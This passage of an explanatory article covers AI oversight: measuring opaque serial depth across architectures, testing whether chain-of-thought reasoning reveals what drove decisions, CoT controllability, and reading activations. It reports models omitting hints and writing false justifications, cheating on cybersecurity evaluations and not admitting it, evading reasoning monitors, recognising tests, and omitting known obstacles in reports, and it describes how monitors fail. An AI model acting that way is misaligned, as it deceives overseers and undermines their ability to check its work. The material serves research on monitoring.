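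Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a calculation takes when any number of gates can run in parallel. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the gates can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. Adding *n* numbers has a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up.

Let *f* be the function that the network computes with its weights fixed. Then

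Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over circuits that compute *f*, of the longest path in the circuit

Taking the minimum makes the result independent of how programmers wrote the code. The minimum covers only circuits whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *S*, the number of weights. Without this restriction, a giant table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit for any function.

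To measure opaque serial depth, an analyst first marks the points in the calculation that people can read, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call interpretable nodes. For each such node *u*, let *f*ᵤ be the function that produces *u* from the nearest readable nodes before it. Then

Opaque serial depth = the maximum, over readable nodes *u*, of Depth(*f*ᵤ)

If every token counts as readable, the opaque serial depth of the shop's model is the depth of one forward pass. The pass that produces the last token determines this depth, because it processes the most text.

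Depth matters for planning in particular. Under conjectures that most complexity theorists believe, shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these problems include planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions whose results are uncertain. A network with limited depth should therefore struggle to plan much within a single pass. This argument is about how difficulty grows with problem size, so it can't be used to work out how many moves ahead a particular model can plan without writing readable steps.

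### From nine steps to 11,662

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's code already describes one such circuit. The algorithm of Brown-Cohen and colleagues works backwards from each readable node, ending each path when it reaches another readable node. At each operation, it adds the operation's own depth to the largest depth among the operations that feed into it.

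Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero (1 step). The layer's depth is 2.
- Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four incoming numbers by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies a ReLU (1 step). The layer's depth is 4.
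- The output neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening both hidden layers from four neurons to eight would raise it only to 11, because each of the two sums would need one more round of additions. A third hidden layer of four neurons would raise it to 13.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of language models whose weights Google has published. The smallest, with a billion weights, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, each position attends to a window of 512 tokens, and in the other four it can attend to the whole text. A windowed layer has a depth of 169, and a layer that covers all *T* tokens has a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ *T*. Reading in the tokens, the final normalisation and the output add 48 steps, so the total is

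22 · 169 + 4 · (151 + 2 log₂ *T*) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*

At the model's maximum length of about 32,000 tokens, log₂ *T* rounds to 15 and the depth is 4,490. The other models in the family have a maximum length of about 128,000 tokens, where log₂ *T* rounds to 17.

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | At maximum length | Automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 | 5,728 |
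| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published an automatic calculator that takes a few seconds to do what can take hours by hand. Its figures are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses shortcuts, such as folding an added constant into a sum the network has to compute anyway.

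Most of the 11,662 steps in the largest model's depth are rounds of addition inside matrix multiplications, so the number doesn't measure how many unread thoughts the model can have in a row. It is more useful for comparisons. For example, doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the 27B model, or less than 0.2%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many sub-networks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. The model had 91 billion weights, about 11 billion of which were active for any one token, and its depth came to 4,096. They compare this with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and conclude that mixture-of-experts models likely have lower depth. This is plausible, since experts run in parallel and adding more of them makes a network wider, not deeper. But the mixture-of-experts model had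 28 layers and a text length of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and its full text length. The difference in length matters little, but the difference in layers accounts for much of the gap. Depth per layer is about 146 for the mixture-of-experts model and 235 for Gemma, and Gemma's extra normalisation steps may explain part of the remaining difference.

### How depth grows in other architectures

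Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculated how depth grows as developers scale up different designs. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the number of activations that represent each token. *T*cot is the number of reasoning steps the model takes before answering. For text diffusion, *C* is the number of tokens the model refines together. O(…) gives the growth rate without constant factors.

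| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Longest unread path |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer (one token at a time) | O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)) | Up through the layers once |
| Recurrent network | O((*L* + *T*) log *D*) | Up through the layers and along the whole text |
| Continuous latent reasoning | O(*L* · *T*cot(log *T* + log *D*)) | Through every reasoning step in turn |
| Text diffusion with readable intermediate text | O(*L*(log *T* + log *D* + log *C*)) | Through one refinement step |
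| Black-box memory | No bound in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | Through every past use of the memory |

A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so a chain of computation can run the length of the text without passing through a readable step. If the text's length *T* grows from a thousand tokens to a million, log₂ *T* only doubles, from about 10 to about 20, but *T* grows a thousandfold.

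In continuous latent reasoning, the model doesn't produce a token between steps. Coconut, a design from Meta, feeds the activations at the top of the network back in at the bottom as the next input, and can repeat this many times before producing any text. A thousand such steps in a model the size of Gemma 3 27B would raise the upper bound from 11,662 to more than 11 million. This calculation assumes that nobody can read the vectors passed around the loop, which is an empirical question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) have begun to study it in Coconut and a related model, CODI, in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*

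Black-box memory would matter most for an agent. If the shop's runtime stored activations instead of written notes about each customer, every conversation could build on the unread results of earlier ones. An overseer could still put an upper bound on the depth of this hidden reasoning by counting how often the system writes to memory, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such bounds to be too high to be reassuring.

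### DiffusionGemma with and without readable steps

Text diffusion models are harder to classify because their intermediate states can be partly text and partly something else. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, is adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that writes one token at a time. DiffusionGemma instead starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens. In each denoising step, it reads the prompt and the whole canvas and predicts the tokens at every position at once. It keeps the highest-confidence predictions and puts new random tokens in the other positions. Later steps can still change any token. Once the predictions settle, the finished canvas joins the prompt and the model starts a new canvas.

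Along with the canvas, the model passes a self-conditioning vector for each position from one step to the next. This vector is an average of the vectors for the possible tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model has just given them. If the model gives "refund" 60% and "voucher" 40%, the average includes both, while the canvas can show only one.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the depth under both assumptions for a text of 256,000 tokens. The original Gemma 4 model has a depth of at most 21,235. DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016 (28.6 times as much) if nobody can read the states between steps, and 23,571 (1.1 times) if people can. The larger figure assumes 48 denoising steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which cuts that depth to about a third.

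These totals are too high because the calculator counts a sorting operation that mixture-of-experts models use only for efficiency. For Gemma 4 31B, a conventional model with more weights, the calculator gives only 13,750. The sort inflates all three totals, so the ratios between them should be more reliable than the totals.

To find out which assumption holds, Engels and colleagues first tested how much of the information in the blended vectors the model needs. They kept only the most probable tokens at each position and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The restricted model matched the unmodified model's scores on programming, mathematics and science tests when they kept either the top eight tokens or every token with a probability above 3%.

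The researchers next checked whether the remaining tokens made sense to a reader. They had the model answer 800 prompts from real users and compared the intermediate tokens with the finished text. A token counted as explained if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, a final token within ten positions of its own. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of tokens were explained even in the first steps. With the top-eight rule, many tokens remained unexplained, especially in later steps. By then the model is usually sure of one token, and the other seven are probably noise, but the researchers cannot rule out that those seven carry hidden reasoning.

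The evidence favours the lower figure for the model as it stands. However, the matching rule is generous. It treats the 50 nearest tokens in the model's embedding space as similar, so it accepts up to about a thousand different tokens at each position. The benchmark scores are also averages, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether some problems need the discarded information. A supplier could remove part of that doubt by keeping the restriction on whenever customers use the model.

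People who can read every intermediate state of a model (variable transparency, as Engels and colleagues call it) may still not be able to tell how it got from one state to the next (algorithmic transparency). Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. The model's early predictions were split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and by step 4 they favoured 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the reasoning after the answer, then went back and changed the 9 to 8, the correct answer. Someone reading only the finished text would think the model had produced the answer before the reasoning.

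In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms and then replaced it. The digit was necessary for the right answer but did not appear in the final text, so an overseer could have seen it only in the intermediate canvases.

DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's output. However, those outputs ran over many canvases, which the model writes in order, much as an ordinary model writes tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that the results depend on how developers built and trained this model. Its self-conditioning vectors are blends of token vectors by construction. A later model with larger canvases or much more reinforcement learning might be harder to read.

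### Deciding in advance what counts as readable

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, reach the opposite verdict on DiffusionGemma and count it as a high-depth model. Most of them work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and they want a measure that a company can apply before it trains a model. Whether a step is readable must therefore follow from the architecture, the training plan and the intended use, without tests on the finished model. They set three conditions:

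- Pre-training must have set up the step to produce material that people understand, which can include code and images as well as text.
- Developers must not have added outputs whose meaning does not come from that training.
- Developers must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different type of data.

As a check on all three, they also require that training not send corrections back through the tokens as if they were adjustable numbers. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, for depth separated by steps rooted in natural language.

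DiffusionGemma fails the second condition because of its blended vectors. Diffusion models that pass only tokens between steps, such as LLaDA and Dream, meet all three conditions. Some designs feed a blend of several likely tokens back into an otherwise ordinary model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these blends readable because the training is unchanged, but Sheffield and colleagues do not, because pre-training did not include such blends. The third condition prevents a form of cheating in which a company could translate a model's activations into long passages of English after each step and then back, so that the system would seem to reason in text while in effect passing its activations around a loop.

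The new rules are more lenient about some recurrent networks. Mamba normally passes a hidden state from token to token, but the same result can be computed in parallel with only a little more depth than a transformer needs, so its NLS depth rises moderately. A looped model applies the same layers several times for each token, which multiplies its depth by the number of passes. In one variant, early passes can read what later passes stored for earlier tokens, so the depth grows with the length of the text.

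An agent's whole episode has the same NLS depth as a single pass at maximum length, provided that its memories, summaries and messages to other agents are all text. The shop therefore did not raise its model's depth when it connected the payment system. The drafting model and the refund agent can do equally long stretches of unread reasoning between tokens, but the agent's reasoning can lead to a payment.

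Sheffield and colleagues also count steps differently. Each gate in their circuits may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. Several operations then fit into one gate, and the depth of Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954 with no change to the model. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ *L* · (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17)

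with both logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, with *L* = 26, *D* = 1,152 and *T* = 32,768, this gives 26 · (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, which is close to the detailed count.

Depth totals depend so much on the counting rules that a claim about depth means little without them. This applies to OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies publish independently verified depths, ideally as multiples of the depth of an open model measured the same way. The proposal also covers prototypes used only internally.

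Depth has grown slowly. Among open models with written reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues found none with an NLS depth above 17,000. If past trends in scaling continue, they expect depth to double every three to four years. Vegesna and Dahal note in *Computational depth is all you need* (2026) that leading models still have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years earlier. They regard this as a missed opportunity. They report that their own language models kept improving up to 128 layers, so developers have a commercial reason to build deeper models.

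### What a low number leaves open

Opaque serial depth limits how much consecutive reasoning a model could do unread, but it doesn't measure how much the model does or what that reasoning is about. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two normalisation procedures of about 100 steps each in every one of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 to its NLS depth. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't contain a plan. Sheffield and colleagues treat the resulting high score as a flaw in their definition.

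Better training can also improve a model's unwritten reasoning without adding depth, by making more use of the same number of steps. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues measured what models can do without a chain of thought. They project that, if trends continue, models could do tasks of about twenty-five minutes this way by 2030. An overseer who tracked only depth would miss most of that change.

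The measure also ignores breadth. Many copies of an agent working in parallel and exchanging activations could do far more unread work than one copy while adding little depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

Greater depth doesn't necessarily reduce written reasoning, either. *On recent results in LLM latent reasoning* discusses the objection that a model with latent reasoning would also be more capable. Such a model might write as much as before and use its extra steps on harder problems. An overseer would then see as much text as before, but the text would show a smaller share of the model's reasoning.

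The result also depends on which steps count as readable, and training can change how readable a step is without changing the architecture. Pre-training on human writing gives words in a chain of thought roughly their usual meaning. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for reaching right answers, whether or not a person can follow the text that led to them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that pre-training has the stronger influence in current models, but that much more reinforcement learning could reverse this. NLS depth would not reflect the resulting loss of readability, because Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count written reasoning as readable even if training has garbled it.

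One way to check a finished model is to paraphrase its reasoning, keeping the meaning a person would see, and let the model continue from the paraphrase. If its answers get worse, it may have relied on something in the original wording that people could not see. The answers may also get worse just because the new wording is unfamiliar, so researchers lightly fine-tune the model on the original or the paraphrased reasoning before comparing the results.

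## Testing whether written reasoning reveals what drove a decision

Opaque serial depth limits how much a model can work out between readable steps, but an overseer also needs to know whether the steps it writes include what decided the outcome. The shop's refund agent might write two paragraphs about the returns policy and then issue the refund because the customer mentioned a lawyer. Researchers test for this by adding an influence themselves, so they know what the reasoning should reveal.

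*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes two properties that such tests can measure, faithfulness and monitorability. Early tests of faithfulness checked whether a model acknowledges the cue that influenced it. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually a second language model, can detect a stated property of the model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. A monitor may work out that the lawyer mattered even if the agent never mentions it, which is good enough for an overseer.

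### Planting a cue

An overseer can run the test in three steps:

1. Run the model many times on the same case without the cue, and record how often a chosen outcome occurs.
2. Add the cue, change nothing else, and run the model again. If the outcome is no more frequent than before, drop the case, because there is no influence for the reasoning to reveal.
3. Take the runs that had the cue and ended in the outcome. Give the monitor the reasoning from each one, and ask whether the cue contributed to the decision.

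Suppose the case is a doubtful claim for opened headphones, the cue is a sentence saying that the customer has spoken to a lawyer, and the outcome is a payment. The agent pays in 30% of runs without the sentence and in 90% of runs with it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores such tests with a method from the benchmark MonitorBench:

R = (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9 ≈ 0.67

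Monitorability score = min(flag rate / R, 1)

The flag rate is the share of these payments that the monitor attributes to the cue, and R is the smallest share that the cue must have caused. Of 100 runs with the lawyer's sentence, 90 end in payment. The agent would have paid in about 30 of the 100 anyway, so the sentence must have caused at least 60 of the 90 payments, which makes R = 60/90 ≈ 0.67. If the monitor flags 36 of the 90, the flag rate is 0.4 and the score is 0.4 / 0.67 = 0.6. Dividing by R avoids marking the reasoning down for not showing an influence on payments that the agent would have made anyway.

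The score is slightly too high, because the sentence may also have led the agent to refuse some claims it would otherwise have paid. If that explains all ten refusals, the sentence caused 70 of the 90 payments, R rises to 0.78 and the score falls to 0.51.

A bigger weakness is that a monitor can get a perfect score by flagging every payment, because the formula only covers runs in which the cue was present. The overseer also has to count false alarms. The g-mean, for example, includes them. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) defines it as the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) and specificity (the share of other cases that it does not flag). A monitor that flags every payment has a specificity of zero, so its g-mean is also zero. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 has a g-mean of √0.72, or about 0.85.

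Chance can also distort the result. If the manager runs each case only five times, the agent may happen to pay more often with the cue even though the cue had no effect. Its reasoning will then score badly for omitting the cue, although the omission is correct. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model, the company filters out such cases and does not report a cue test if fewer than 10% of its cases show a detectable effect.

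The monitor may also cause a low score. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proves a bound on the monitor's error that is the sum of two parts. The first, the information gap, is the error in the monitor's predictions of what the agent will do after writing a given piece of reasoning. If the refund agent tends to write "goodwill case" before refunding customers who threaten it, a monitor without this information will miss the signal. The second, the elicitation error, is the error in the monitor's answers to the overseer's question even when it has accurate information about what the agent will do, perhaps because the question is vague.

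A stronger monitor or a clearer question can reduce the elicitation error. Using a copy of the agent as the monitor removes the information gap, since the copy has the same habits. But the copy may excuse the same behaviour the agent does, which is elicitation error as the proof defines it.

### Hints that models leave out

Earlier studies tested only whether a model mentions a hint that changed its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes one from April 2025, in which researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned them 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those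 answers without mentioning the hints.

Both models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The percentages also count only explicit mentions and leave out what a monitor could infer.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. One example asks whether you could transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model reasoned that the coin would probably sink and answered no. When the prompt included a professor's supposed opinion as a hint, the steps changed but did not mention the professor.

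Zaman and Srivastava also applied other measures of faithfulness to explanations that had failed the hint test. One replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler and checks whether the answer changes, which shows whether the model was using the text. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the failed explanations counted as faithful under such measures.

The hint test and the filler test can disagree about the same run and both be right. Suppose the sentence about a lawyer leads the refund agent to write that the seal on the box was probably faulty, and the agent pays because of what it wrote. The text passes the filler test because the payment depended on it, but fails the hint test because it doesn't mention the lawyer. A manager who reads it will check the seals without learning that the mention of a lawyer influenced the agent, and customers will keep mentioning lawyers.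 The reply by Zaman and Srivastava therefore corrects the view that written reasoning has no effect on the decision if it leaves out a hint. It is less useful to an overseer who wants to know what led to the reasoning, because the monitor can still miss the cue.

### What OpenAI's test suite found

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), by Guan and colleagues, presents a much broader set of tests, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some are cue tests. Others, which OpenAI calls process evaluations, use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to predict behaviour that researchers can check directly, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

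In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers. This makes sense for the refund agent, because the action record shows a payment of 40 euros but not why the agent made it. OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitorability was very low, however, on Scruples, a test of whether reasoning shows that a model is trying to please the user.

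Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pre-training compute varied about a hundredfold, gave them the same reinforcement learning tasks, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could come close to the ability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a monitorability tax. The shop could accept this tax by using a smaller model for refunds and giving it more time to reason. However, OpenAI trained each model only once and measured ability on mathematics, science and programming, so the size of the tax for customer service is unknown.

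OpenAI also checked two large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful loss of monitorability and some improvement early in training. Two runs is a small sample, and OpenAI said that much larger runs might have a different effect.

Stronger monitors generally detected more. When OpenAI let monitors reason for longer, their results improved faster if they could read the model's reasoning than if they saw only its actions. An overseer may have to use a weaker but trusted model to monitor a stronger one. Letting the monitor reason for longer can partly make up for the difference.

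Overseers can also question a model after it has acted. In preliminary tests on four models, OpenAI kept each model's original reasoning in context and asked follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. The questions helped monitors, especially when the original reasoning was short. They helped less when monitors saw only the model's answer and not the new reasoning it wrote before answering. A manager who asks the refund agent why it paid should therefore read the agent's reasoning as well as its reply.

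Replies alone have also been a poor check on rule-breaking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each and found that all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked, the models identified their own cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI's monitor read both reasoning and actions. Some models wrote almost no reasoning about the step it flagged, which leaves a monitor little to read. Others considered whether an action was cheating and took it anyway. Their reasoning is informative, but it can prevent harm only if a monitor or a person acts on it in time.

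OpenAI has published test data and code from the suite and said it will report the results in system cards for its future reasoning models. According to the card for GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning revealed less to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. But a gap remained even at greater lengths in a test where a patient's opinion shifted the model's answers to health questions, because the reasoning seemed to justify the answers independently of that opinion.

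Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but some of the improvement was not real. In one test, Astra scored higher because it was worse at concealing a leak that both models had carried out. In another, Sol scored lower because some of its innocent work looked suspicious to the monitor. OpenAI read through a test about asking the user for confirmation and found that most of the monitor's misses came from disagreements with the grader about what had happened, not from hidden reasoning. An overseer who compares two models by score alone could easily draw the wrong conclusion, so it is worth reading at least a sample of the transcripts.

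### When more reasoning led to more misses

A later AISI result is an exception to the general finding that reasoning helps a monitor. Exame reports that, in a simulated security exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also received the full reasoning.

An ideal monitor would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help, so the result points to a problem in how this monitor used the text. A plausible justification may have led it to accept a violation, or the extra length may have distracted it. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card does not explain the drop or give the number of records used in the comparison.

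The card's figures cover only misses, so the monitor might also have raised fewer false alarms when it read the reasoning. Its miss rate rose from 19% to 51%, which means its sensitivity fell from 0.81 to 0.49. Even if reading the reasoning had removed every false alarm, the g-mean would have improved only if the monitor had wrongly flagged more than about 40% of innocent records when it saw the actions alone.

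AISI also warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. This is the drawback of monitoring an agent with a related model, although such a model would interpret the agent's behavior better than an unrelated one. AISI had little choice of monitor because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. According to Exame, AISI said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

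Reasoning usually helped in a suite of 24 environments, and one simulation with one pair of models does not outweigh that evidence. Overseers still have reason to test each monitor with and without the reasoning before relying on it. They could also run the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once on the full record, and investigate a case if either run flags it. In AISI's exercise, this would have missed at most 19% of violations but produced more false alarms for someone to check.

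### How far models can control what they write

Even good results on these tests might not last if a model could freely change its written reasoning and still do the task. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a measure of this ability called controllability. Its test set, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning. The instruction might be to avoid certain words, write only in lower case or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction. A low score is better for an overseer because it suggests the model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning.

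OpenAI reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. The models included versions of GPT-5, Claude, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI states its upper limit only for current frontier models, which may explain why it left out that older model.

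The failures did not come from misunderstanding the instructions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noted the mistake in its reasoning and then used it four more times. The same models followed such instructions much better in their final answers, scoring from 37.8% to 69.3%.

OpenAI found that controllability was somewhat higher in larger models but lower when models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. The company concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

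The scores have since risen. The GPT-6 Astra card compares three models on reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because length strongly affects the scores. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of these texts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. These figures cover only the question-answering tasks, though OpenAI found that results on those tasks closely matched results on the whole set. The increase appeared in all three groups of questions and for all eight types of instruction. The low scores in March were a reason to trust written reasoning, but that reason does not apply to Astra.

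Following an instruction about reasoning is different from disguising it unprompted. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models and found that their relationship depended on the types of instruction and monitoring test. A model that can write its reasoning in lower case on request is not necessarily harder to monitor. The ability to leave out a topic seems more relevant to oversight, so a single average across instruction types can hide the most important result.

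Some direct evidence comes from tests in which the model had a reason to hide something. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra sometimes wrote less reasoning when researchers told it that a monitor would read the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), most of the evidence that Astra could escape detection comes from tests that instruct it to do so. OpenAI also reports that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, and that it found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. If Astra cannot do this, tasks too hard to do without written reasoning should still leave something for a monitor to find.

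The protection this gives depends on how hard a task must be before the model needs to write out its reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best among tested models was about 6 minutes. Ward and colleagues had projected about 25 minutes for 2030, though the two estimates may not be comparable. Deciding whether to pay a refund takes far less calculation than a competition problem, so an overseer cannot assume that the refund agent needs to write down its reasons to reach a decision.

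AISI also found that newer models were better at omitting specified content when instructed to, but still had difficulty keeping this up when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. In the report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

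GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model in OpenAI's series, continued the trend in at least some respects. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reports that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. The card also reports more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning the model more often recognises that it is probably in a test, which makes good test results harder to trust. It also reports that the model was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. Mowshowitz reads the card as showing that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw both reasoning and actions, but he expects monitoring of reasoning alone to lose most of its value soon. Better evasion "in some tests" does not support so strong a forecast, but the change is in the same direction as the one between the two previous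 models.

### Where the check applies

The first two steps of the cue test work for almost any system, because they need only an input the overseer can change and an outcome they can record. A tester can add a word to an image generator's prompt and compare the pictures, or move one pawn and see whether a chess program still chooses the same move. Both comparisons show whether the change affected the result. The third step needs written reasoning, which these systems do not produce.

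| System | Cue an overseer could add | Outcome to record | What a monitor can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model that reasons before drafting | A sentence in the customer's message | Whether the draft offers a refund | The reasoning and the draft |
| Refund agent that reasons in text | A sentence in the message or a note in the customer's record | Whether the agent pays | The reasoning, the tool calls and the replies |
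| Image generator | A word in the prompt | Whether the picture contains a given feature | The picture only |
| Game-playing policy | A change to the position | Which move it plays | The moves only |

The division is therefore between systems that reason in text and systems that don't, and both groups include agents and generative models. A monitor can also read the reasoning of text diffusion models. Engels and colleagues used OpenAI's suite to compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, and DiffusionGemma did about as well even though it wrote less reasoning, which is normally a disadvantage. They could not test how well a monitor detects misbehaviour on the one public outcome-property dataset, because DiffusionGemma did not misbehave there. This problem will become more common if models become better behaved.

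A monitor has more evidence about the shop's refund agent than about its drafting model. The agent's tool calls show what it did, and the payment system independently records whether money left the account. But the evidence may be spread over a long exchange. In OpenAI's confirmation test, the model sometimes relied on approval that the user gave in a later message, and a monitor reading only the reasoning could not see that approval. If the refund agent reads a note in step 3 and pays in step 12, the monitor needs the record from step 3 as well.

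Testing written reasoning may be impossible if the developer withholds it. When OpenAI compared its own models with those of other developers, it used three that provide their full reasoning. A shop whose supplier withholds the reasoning can still find out that a lawyer's name raises payments from 30% to 90%, but it can't check whether someone reading the agent's reasoning would have noticed.

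## Reading a model's internal activations

When a system doesn't write out its reasoning, or its supplier withholds it, an overseer can still study the network's activations. Anyone who has the model's weights can record the activations. In the shop's case, that is the supplier.

One layer of a large language model produces thousands of numbers for each token. Researchers want to know what information those numbers carry and whether the model uses it.

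### Why single neurons mislead

The obvious approach is to take one number at a time, which researchers call a neuron, and note which inputs make it large. This often fails because networks seem to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and an activation is the sum of a few such patterns:

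*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *h* is the list of activations, *d*ⱼ is the direction for concept *j*, and *z*ⱼ is how strongly that concept is present. The number of concepts *m* exceeds the number of neurons, but for any one input most of the *z*ⱼ are zero.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to represent refunds, delivery and fraud. It could use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. If the first neuron reads −0.5, the message may be about delivery or fraud, and only the second neuron shows which. If the message is about both, the two patterns add up to (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of a refund. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts occur together, and researchers have to look for directions instead of neurons. (Some have also trained networks whose weights are mostly zero, which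 makes single neurons easier to interpret.)

### Five methods, from cheapest to most expensive

| Method | What the researcher needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from inputs labelled for one property | A score for that property |
| Activation patching | Two similar inputs that lead to different outputs | The effect of one part of the network on the output |
| Sparse autoencoder | A very large set of unlabelled activations | A dictionary of directions, which someone then has to label |
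| Circuit tracing | A trained dictionary, one input and one output | A graph of the directions that contributed to the output |
| Natural language autoencoder | Unlabelled activations and two more copies of the model to train | A short text about any chosen activation |

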